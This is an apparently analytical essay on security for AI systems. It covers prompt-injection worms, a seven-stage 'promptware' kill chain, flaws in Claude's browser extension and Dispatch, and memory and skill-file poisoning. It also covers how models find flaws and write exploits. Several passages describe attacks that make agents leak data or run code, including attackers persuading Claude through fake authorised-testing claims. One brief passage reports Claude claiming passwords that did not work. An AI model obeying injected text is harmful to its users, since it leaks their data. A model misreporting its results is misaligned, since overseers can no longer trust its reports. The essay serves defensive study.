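The worm can't send the stolen details to its author, because the mail program chooses the recipient and the model writes only the text. It can still embarrass people or spread spam and propaganda. A user who reads the draft can also see the private details. Cohen and colleagues call the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this means only that nobody has to open a link or attachment. The assistant must still store, fetch and process the message automatically. *Responsible Development of Offensive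 AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on a newer model, Falcon3, but these are laboratory results, not an outbreak on public email systems.

Copying also makes the worm easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares the assistant's output with the messages it fetched. It caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary emails. They did not test the filter against an attacker who tries to evade it, for example by having the model reword each copy.

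### The promptware kill chain

Ben Nassi, who worked on both studies, later helped to describe the steps that such attacks have in common. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February essay based on the longer paper of the same name, use "promptware" for prompts that work like malware. They divide an attack into seven stages. (Security analysts borrowed the term "kill chain" from the military for the sequence of steps in an intrusion.)

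| Stage | What happens | Calendar invitation | Email worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | Title of the invitation | Email |
| 2. Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its restrictions | Delayed instruction | Role-play |
| 3. Reconnaissance | The model works out what data and tools it can reach | Not shown | Not shown |
| 4. Persistence | The text stays where the assistant will read it again | Stays in the calendar | Stays in stored mail |
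| 5. Command and control | The assistant fetches new orders from the attacker | Not shown | Not shown |
| 6. Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other apps, devices or people | Assistant opens Zoom | Worm copies itself to recipients |
| 7. Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Live video of the user | Leak of private data |

An attacker ordinarily does reconnaissance before breaking in, but in a prompt injection attack it comes afterwards, because the attacker uses the injected text to make the victim's own model gather the information. An attacker who already knows the target can skip this stage, as happened in both studies. Command and control is also optional, and it works only if the injected text persists and the assistant can fetch material from the internet.

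Other researchers have demonstrated both missing stages. In August 2024, one group used a prompt to make an application's model identify its own assets and choose what to attack. In October 2024, researchers used a web page to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which made ChatGPT keep checking the code-sharing site GitHub for new commands.

Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They report in their abstract that at least 21 of the attacks covered four or more stages, but in their introduction they put the number at 15 or more. They argue that attacks have grown from two or three stages to as many as five. This trend is uncertain because they chose prominent cases, only three of them from 2023, and many were demonstrations by researchers. More stages don't necessarily mean more harm, since an agent can delete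 a user's files in response to a single injected instruction. The framework is more useful for planning defences, because a company that can't keep malicious text out can still stop it from persisting or spreading.

### Browser assistants

Agents are also a new test of the claim that makers leave new inputs undefended. In the cases that follow, a flaw is ordinary if it would exist with any model, and it comes from the model if the attack depends on the model following text it should ignore.

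Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic, reads pages and clicks buttons using the accounts its user is logged in to. Anthropic began a limited test in August 2025. When the extension acted without approval, injections succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added safeguards and 11.2% of the time afterward. Willison called the lower figure "catastrophic", and Anthropic advised against letting the extension act without approval.

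The flaws that researchers later found in how Claude's products connect to the browser were mostly ordinary:

| Flaw | What the product trusted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | Pages on other Anthropic addresses as well as claude.ai | Fixed on 15 January 2026 |
| ClaudeBleed | Any script running on claude.ai | Reported in late April 2026, partly fixed in May |
| Forged click | Any click on a certain button, real or simulated | Reported on 21 May 2026, unpatched on 14 July |
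| Dispatch | Any logged-in session on claude.ai | Reported on 14 May 2026, feature to be retired |

ShadowPrompt let any website send instructions to the extension through a vulnerable component on an Anthropic address. According to BeyondMachines, Anthropic fixed it by accepting messages only from claude.ai itself. But other extensions can run scripts on claude.ai. LayerX, a browser security company, showed that an extension with no special permissions could use such a script to give Claude any instruction. LayerX called this a confused-deputy problem. In response, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar.

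The security company Manifold Security then found that the extension starts these tasks after a click on a certain button on claude.ai, without checking that a person clicked it. Another extension can therefore create the button and simulate a click in six lines of code. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the May change limited what callers could request but did not restrict which callers could make requests.

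By default, the user had to approve the task. In the "Act without asking" mode, the task ran silently, which raised Manifold's severity score for the flaw from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed the flaw. The attack worked with every Claude model Manifold tried, and the researchers said one line of code would fix the flaw.

Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it, saying the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold found the same code in the 7 July version, eight releases later. Manifold had also reported that a setting in the side panel's web address could switch off permission checks. Anthropic replied that only the extension sets it, for tasks the user has already allowed to run unattended. Nobody has shown a way to reach that setting from outside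 the extension.

Anthropic later took the extension out of beta. Instead of asking the user before every action, it now approves actions automatically, though users can switch this off. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that compares each action with what the user asked for. In tests with this and other safeguards on, injections succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against Claude Opus 5. The tests covered malicious text on web pages, not forged clicks. A forged click reaches Claude as the user's own request, so the classifier would probably find no mismatch to block. The announcement doesn't mention the forged-click flaw.

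Dispatch, which let people send tasks from a phone or browser to the Claude program on their computer, had a more serious flaw. *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman's November 2026 report for the company Forever Security, describes how a browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on the computer. The extension sent four prompts and clicked the "Allow" buttons itself, because they appeared on a page it controlled. Approval adds no protection if an attacker can give it, so it should carry no weight in the count of pairs.

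Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, and the extension sent a reassuring message in the user's name. The attack exploited an ordinary flaw and also persuaded the model. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman wrote on 4 November that the flaw would remain exploitable until Dispatch was retired, and that other Claude features share the design. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks and so has a commercial interest in the broader warning, but the demonstration is specific.

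### Connectors, add-ons and memory

Agents reach many outside services through connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A connector gives the model a list of tools, each described in ordinary language. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of weakness in this setup. The first is an ordinary bug in the connector's code, such as running part of a request as a command. The second comes from the model, which reads the tool descriptions as trusted text, so a malicious description can change its behavior even if the code is flawless.

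Attackers can combine a model's mistake with an ordinary software flaw. In CurXecute, a July 2025 attack on the coding tool Cursor, a message in a chat channel made the agent change the file that lists its connectors. Cursor then ran the new entry without asking the user for approval, a flaw that its makers fixed the same month. On Brodt and colleagues' list, the first attack through a connector dates from April 2025, five months after the connector standard appeared.

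People can also install skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that teach an agent a task. Like macros in Word documents, skills put commands in something that people share as a document. A virus scanner can look for malicious code in a skill, but a harmful instruction may be an ordinary English sentence. Yang and colleagues therefore use a language model to examine skills, and treat each skill as untrusted because it may contain a prompt injection aimed at that model. In January 2026, researchers used a skill file to make Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent send a user's files to an attacker. This weakness comes from the model, because an agent is supposed to follow the skills its user installs. Better checks before installation would reduce the risk but not remove it.

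An injected instruction saved in an assistant's long-term memory enters every later conversation, whereas one in an old email works only when the assistant retrieves that email. In September 2024, seven months after OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT, a researcher showed that a web page could plant an instruction there that kept sending the user's conversations to an attacker. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data out, but web pages could still write to memory. Researchers demonstrated similar attacks on the coding tool Windsurf in August 2025 and on ChatGPT again in January 2026. These attacks are possible because the model fails to distinguish instructions from data, but letting it save memories after reading a stranger's page is an ordinary design choice, and Nassi and colleagues suggest a rule against it.

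### How agents compare with earlier platforms

These cases fit the historical claim well, because makers again connected new inputs to powerful functions before working out who could use them. Some of the mistakes were also old ones. Failing to check whether a click is real is about as basic as failing to check the length of a request, the error that the Morris worm exploited.

The quiet period that Clark and colleagues found after software releases seems to have been short for agents. Researchers found weaknesses in connectors and memory within months, and Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams published separate attacks on agents within about ten days in July. Most of these attacks came from people who reported them, and none is known to have spread like Mirai. Repairs were less consistent. Cursor's took weeks, and the forged-click flaw was still present after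 eight releases.

Default settings matter as much for agents as they did for cameras. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-copying attack on a widely used agent platform with five models, and the attack succeeded 63% of the time. The platform already had a sandbox that stopped the worm completely, but operators rarely turned it on, according to a survey of publicly visible installations. The study recommends that makers ship the restrictive settings as the default. This would make agents less convenient at the stage when, according to Anderson, makers are competing for users.

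## How AI changes attacks on ordinary software

Attackers can target classifiers, language models and agents, but they can also use AI to attack software that does not learn from data, such as a browser, an operating system or the camera's settings page. This software has familiar weaknesses, such as buffer overflows. AI changes how much time, money and skill attackers need to find and exploit them, and how much defenders need to find and fix them.

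An attack on ordinary software can involve four kinds of work: finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it, tricking someone into handing over a password, and running the intrusion, which means moving from machine to machine until the attacker reaches something worth stealing. Tricking someone can replace the first two. AI has not advanced equally in all four, so evidence of what it can do in one is a poor guide to what it can do in the others.

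### Finding flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, most of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

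In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let a stranger crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

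Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before similar models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders can't check most of these. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public record covers only the flaws it reports to open-source projects, not those that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products.

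*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, looked at serious flaws published by 21 large organisations. The number of these flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of the increase is due to the model and how much to the money, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so companies were searching much harder than before.

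Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which its maker, Mozilla, rated as high-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 when it tested Mythos Preview on a later version. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's figures are evidence against this claim, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

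Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. The second is open to dispute. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. However, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of the affected programs' maintainers. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers' ratings are probably the better guide to risk, because maintainers know how people use their programs and which parts an outsider can reach.

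### Writing exploits

Progress in writing exploits is much clearer. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, and it succeeded twice. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as a main reason for the model's restricted release.

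Attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch that fixes it. Anyone can compare the software before and after the patch to work out what the maker repaired, then attack devices that haven't installed the patch. This used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry malware of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and in a 2020 review by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

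*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) timed how long models needed to develop exploits. The models started with 18 patches for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows, and they had no source code for Windows.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
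| Working exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had judged that attackers were less likely, or unlikely, to exploit 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, but the model could trigger 13 of those 14.

An attacker would have needed more flaws to take over a user's machine with these exploits. The Windows exploits give full control of a computer only to someone who can already run programs on it, and the Firefox tests ran one part of the browser separately from the rest. Xiao and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview, but outside evaluators also rank the model first. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses ExploitBench, an academic test of exploit writing whose development Anthropic supported. On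 this test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

### Running an intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The model did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment, but Epoch AI notes that the version released to Glasswing partners later did so in three of ten attempts.

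The simulated networks had nobody defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, badly defended networks once it had access, but left open whether it could beat good defences.

Newer models do better. CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, also requires a model to complete whole operations. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs. In October Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards completed 34 of 50 tasks, or 68%, though the two models may not have been given the same tasks. Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 tasks at the first prompt for ordinary customers. Customers Anthropic has vetted for defensive work could get through on four tasks, and those vetted for authorised attacks faced no blocks. An attacker therefore has to get past the filters, pass the vetting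 under false pretences or use a model without such controls.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had broken the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

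The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists such cases among the notable developments of the previous year. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the first edition treated AI-assisted attacks as largely hypothetical. The new evidence comes mainly from AI companies, which see only how people use the companies' own models. They will miss attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so the known cases are a minimum.

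### Deceiving people

The ILOVEYOU virus sent everyone the same message, but a language model can look up each target and write a different message for each. In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tried this on 101 volunteers. Of those who received an email that an AI system had researched and written by itself, 54% clicked the link. Emails by human experts had the same click rate, compared with 12% for a generic message. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI system only roughly matched the experts, but it clearly saved labour.

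Attackers can also copy voices and faces. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of coworkers. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are remains limited.

Patches don't help here, because the flaw is in a person's judgement or a company's procedures. But AI can help defenders too. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made calls impersonating the customer.

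### Anderson's bug-hunting model

If attackers and defenders both get better tools, it isn't obvious who gains. A model Anderson devised in 2001 can be adapted to this question. In it, Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian has to stop him by finding each bug first. The software has a million bugs, and each turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year and Brian for 10 million.

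In a year Paddy can expect to find 1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 bugs, which is one. The chance that Brian finds any particular bug in H hours is

1 − exp(−H ÷ 1,000,000,000)

With H = 10,000,000, this is about 1%, so Brian finds roughly 10,000 bugs but almost certainly not Paddy's. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from his inputs.) So when an attacker with one ten-thousandth of the defender's resources finds a bug, there is still a 99% chance that the defender doesn't know about it.

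Now suppose that AI makes every hour of testing worth k hours. Paddy finds k bugs, and the chance that Brian has missed any one of them falls to exp(−k/100):

bugs that only the attacker knows = k × exp(−k/100)

| Speed-up for both sides (k) | Share of all bugs the defender knows | Bugs only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 300 | 95% | 15 |
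| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.05 |

At first the attacker gains almost in proportion to the speed-up, because the defender still knows so few of the bugs. The attacker's advantage peaks at k = 100, then falls as the supply of bugs runs out. Above about k = 650, the attacker is worse off than before AI existed. On these numbers, a moderate improvement in the tools is more dangerous than a very large one.

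The model also gives a reason to let defenders have a new tool first. A hundredfold speed-up lowers the attacker's expected number of secret bugs from 0.99 to 0.37 if only the defender gets it, and raises that number to 99 if only the attacker does.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

The values of k at which the balance tips come from invented inputs, so nobody can use them to work out where the world is on the curve. Some of the assumptions are also wrong in ways that change the curve's shape.

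A tool that finds easy bugs a thousand times faster may be little help with those that appear only under a rare combination of conditions. AI is best at finding memory errors such as buffer overflows, because a crash confirms that the flaw is real. A missing permission check doesn't cause a crash, and finding one requires understanding what the program should do. Defenders might therefore fix the memory errors and still leave attackers plenty of other flaws.

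Attackers and defenders who use the same model will tend to find the same bugs, which favours the defender. People who report flaws already find some of the same ones. Garrity counted 18 of Anthropic's published findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

New bugs also keep appearing because programmers keep adding code, much of it now written with AI. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites tests in which models produced vulnerable code between 9.8% and 42.1% of the time. Those tests used older models, but new code adds to the bugs defenders are trying to eliminate, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

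The most damaging assumption is that a bug stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender knows about it. In practice somebody has to write a patch and somebody has to install it. If u is the share of known bugs that stay open on the device under attack, then

usable bugs = k × [exp(−k/100) + u × (1 − exp(−k/100))]

With u = 10%, the attacker has about 43 usable bugs at k = 100 and 100 at k = 1,000, so the curve no longer has a protective end. On a device that gets no updates, such as many of the cameras that Mirai infected, u is 100% and the attacker can use every bug they find, however hard the defender searches. Each patch for a newer model makes this worse by revealing a flaw that remains open in the old one.

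The first delay is in writing the patches. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source programs, which on 2 November stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

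Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. More than 3,000 of the reports had reached them without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a lower figure of 217 fixes. It takes that figure from Anthropic's detailed ledger, which has never matched Anthropic's summary count. On either figure, AI is finding flaws much faster than maintainers are repairing them.

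Anderson had foreseen this in his example, where Brian sends Microsoft so many reports that Microsoft stops reading them. In May, Anthropic said that some open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repair their own code are faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

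### The case that AI favours attackers

An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Livshits argues that AI makes this imbalance worse. When a defender's AI searches a large program and finds no flaws, that is weak evidence that there are none, because it may not have examined the part that contains one. An attacker with a stronger model, more computing power or a good guess about where to look can still find the flaw. Defenders, unlike attackers, also have to test without disrupting the systems they protect. Code that withstood every attack last year may be vulnerable to attackers using this year's models, so old software becomes less secure even if nobody changes it.

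The number of people able to attack software is also growing. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. A model that can read an unfamiliar program in hours should also shorten the quiet period after a release, if that period depends on how long attackers take to learn the system. Restricting access to such models only delays these effects. Mosk, whose study of Glasswing is discussed below, cites an AI Security Institute finding that two leading Chinese models perform about as well on these tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

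### The case that it favours defenders

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run, although they accept that attackers may gain first. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now routinely use them to find bugs first. Developers have the source code and can search it for bugs before release, when attackers can't reach the software and no one has to install a fix.

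They can also remove whole classes of bugs at once. Anderson suggested in 2001 that if half the dangerous bugs were of one type, a new compiler might eliminate that half. Xiao and colleagues likewise recommend today that critical components be rewritten in programming languages that prevent most memory errors. Another idea is to protect systems until they are patched. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, a free tool that uses AI-generated shields to block exploits on Linux systems without shutting the systems down.

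The best evidence on what has happened so far comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a November study of more than 177,000 published vulnerabilities. It compares 13 early members of Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix reported ones. Outside researchers who had worked only on the members' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, so those companies may share some of the benefit.

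The share of the members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting level of 1.4%. The share fell because many more flaws were published, while the number exploited did not change. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000 one year and 14 out of 2,800 the next, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.5% without making anyone safer. The result does suggest that publishing many more flaws gave attackers no visible help. VulnCheck's count is consistent with this. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two.

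Anderson's model predicts that a large enough speed-up should also reduce the number of exploited flaws, but that number had not fallen by October. It may be too early to see a drop, since many of the flaws are still waiting for patches. The comparison also has weaknesses, because Anthropic chose the members and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. Mosk also can't see whether users installed the fixes.

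That last gap matters most for the balance between attackers and defenders, because the benefit of finding a flaw depends on how fast the fix reaches the device. Firefox updates itself, and Mozilla has moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases. Microsoft's automatic service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of their computers, and Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before the first computer got the patch. Industrial controllers, medical devices and household gadgets can wait months for a patch or never get one. AI will probably make well-maintained software safer after a difficult transition, while making devices like these easier to attack for as long as they stay in use.

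## Whether attacks on learned systems are a different kind

A maker can write a patch for a buffer overflow, even if many owners never install it. The second claim is that learned systems have weaknesses nobody can patch. Marcus Comiter argued for it in 2019 in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard report for policymakers. The report deals with altered inputs and poisoned training data, since prompt injection didn't yet have a name. The argument has four premises:

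1. The attacks need no programming error. They work even on a system that its makers trained carefully on sound data.
2. The weakness comes from learning itself. Models learn patterns that are easy to disrupt, they depend entirely on their data, and nobody fully understands what they have learned. No patch can therefore remove the weakness.
3. Physical objects and published data can carry the attacks, so an attacker may not even need a computer.
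4. Existing security practice works by finding and correcting mistakes, so it isn't enough against weaknesses that aren't mistakes.

Comiter concludes that these attacks are "fundamentally different from traditional cyberattacks", and that regulators should therefore require anyone using AI for high-risk purposes to assess whether AI is suitable at all, make attacks harder and plan for the ones that succeed.

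### Attacks without a programming error

The first premise is true, but it is also true of many attacks on ordinary software. The camera with the factory password ran as its programmers intended, and CERT/CC counts design decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities. Comiter says only that traditional vulnerabilities "generally" come from errors by programmers or users, which allows for such exceptions.

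*Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019) treats attacks on learned systems as a design problem. It sorts the attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the system or extracts secrets from it, and by whether the target is the input, the training data or the model, which gives six categories. It calls for engineers to look for weak points in a system's design while they are building it, as they already do for other software.

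A defender of Comiter could reply that whoever chose the factory password could easily have chosen a better one, whereas nobody knows how to build a person detector that can't be fooled. This is a good reply, but it relies on the second premise, the absence of a fix. Without that premise, the absence of a programming error doesn't set learned systems apart.

### Weaknesses without a patch

*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting AI agents, points out that researchers published the first attacks on learning algorithms more than twenty years ago. It adds that nobody has found a defence against adversarial examples with security guarantees. That is slightly too strong. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter studied a defence that classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. They proved that no change below a certain total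 size can alter that answer, apart from a small chance of error in the sampling. The total size of a change is

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

where each δ is the change to one pixel value. On the task with 1,000 categories, the defence guaranteed the right answer for 49% of pictures against any change of total size up to 0.5. But a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Spread evenly over all of them, a change of total size 0.5 alters each by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step that a normal image file can record. The attacks of 4/255 per value that researchers use to test robust models can have a total size of about 6, twelve times too large for the guarantee.

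Some ordinary systems also have weaknesses without a patch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors, which start computations before it is certain they are needed and leave traces that can reveal another program's secrets. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach, was designed assuming that networks would be honest. In both cases the industry blocks known attacks, makes others harder to carry out and adds further layers of defence, and it could do the same for AI.

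These examples show that an unpatchable weakness needn't involve learning. But they are exceptions, because a small change to the code fixes most ordinary flaws. Engineers also know roughly what a more secure processor or protocol would look like, and the main obstacle is the cost of replacing the old one. Nobody has a secure replacement for models that are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The second premise is therefore well supported for current methods, but it goes too far as a claim about learning in general, because people also learn from examples and don't seem to share the weakness. Comiter sometimes calls the weakness "inherent", but also allows that researchers may find a technical solution to some of these problems.

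### When the weakness is known and the remedy isn't

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software has to decide whether to report it or keep it secret. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret to exploit it, and critics blamed the agency when the flaw later helped WannaCry spread. The choice matters because few people know about the flaw and the maker can usually fix it once told.

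Comiter argues that the weaknesses of learned systems are publicly known but have no remedy. A government that wants to attack an enemy's AI therefore gives up less by staying silent, since a report wouldn't lead to a patch. If somebody found a defence, deciding whether to publish it would be difficult. Comiter's example is the Uighurs in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese government tracks with facial recognition. Specially patterned glasses can defeat some of these systems. Publishing a defence against the glasses would protect police cameras in democracies, but it would also stop the glasses from protecting people in Xinjiang.

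This reversal applies to the general weakness but much less to particular attacks. It is well known that injected text can mislead an assistant, but not which text will get past a given assistant next month. When researchers showed Google their calendar invitations, Google could block those and many variations. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording the general weakness and each specific attack separately, as security catalogues already do for buffer overflows in general and for an overflow in one product. Reporting an attack is therefore still useful, but less so than reporting an ordinary flaw, because an attacker can often find another wording.

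### Tape and inflatable tanks

Floppy disks carried cyberattacks in the 1980s, although Comiter writes that physical objects can now do so for the first time. In 2011, researchers took over a car with an altered song on a disc. A piece of tape on a stop sign differs from both because it carries no computer files, but that kind of attack also has precedents. In 2002, the Japanese researcher Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues fooled commercial fingerprint readers with gelatin fingers.

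Comiter opens with an even older analogy. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies set up inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German reconnaissance mistook them for an army. Comiter calls this "the same flaw that dooms AI algorithms". If so, people have the flaw too, and it is much older than machine learning.

The third premise is more convincing when applied to data. Propagandists have always published false information, but a page that gets into a training set can affect every product built on the resulting model, including products that didn't exist when somebody wrote the page.

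How much damage physical attacks would do is less clear. Comiter imagines a terrorist paralysing a city's traffic with $1.50 worth of tape, but when Wang and colleagues tried published sticker and poster attacks on four recent car models, the attacks fooled only one.

### Spam filters and confidence tricks

The fourth premise, that existing practice isn't enough, depends on how well people have coped with similar weaknesses before. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) report on a workshop of security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials. They note that spammers have been evading learned filters for decades, and they don't regard the weaknesses of newer models as different in kind.

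Early spam filters worked much like the linear classifier. Each word had a weight learned from past mail, and the filter blocked a message if the total was too high. Spammers therefore added harmless words with negative weights. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how well this worked against two types of filter. A spammer who got no feedback could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30 words. Attackers who alter pictures have the same two options, transfer and queries.

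Mail companies never found a patch for this. They constantly retrained their filters, and they also began checking which server a message came from and blocking senders with a bad record. Spam is still a nuisance, but email remains usable. Ordinary practice can therefore limit the damage from a weakness it can't remove, at least where each failure does little harm. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds, but a successful injection can send the contents of a mailbox to a stranger.

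Musser and colleagues think existing methods of managing security risks can cover AI if companies adapt them, but they list several complications. Fixing a weakness may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work. A weakness may disappear when a company updates its model with new data, or exist in only some of the versions running on different devices. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack, since someone may wear sunglasses to evade a facial recognition system or to protect their eyes from the sun.

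Confidence tricks on people are another precedent. Bruce Schneier's January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. Companies can't fix this weakness with a patch, so they rely on training, procedures and rules about who has to approve what. These measures resemble the limits that David C recommends for language models.

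Tricking a language model is only partly like tricking a person. Schneier points out that people often stop when something feels wrong, while a language model tends to carry on and is more likely to comply because its makers designed it to please. Attackers can also rehearse on a model, since a text that works on one copy will probably work on other copies in the same setting, whereas a story that fools one manager may fail with the next. For a similar reason, Comiter worried about many companies sharing one AI system.

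Even Comiter thinks existing security practice has some use. An attacker who wants to compute an altered picture or poison a dataset often needs to steal or change files first, and ordinary defences make that harder.

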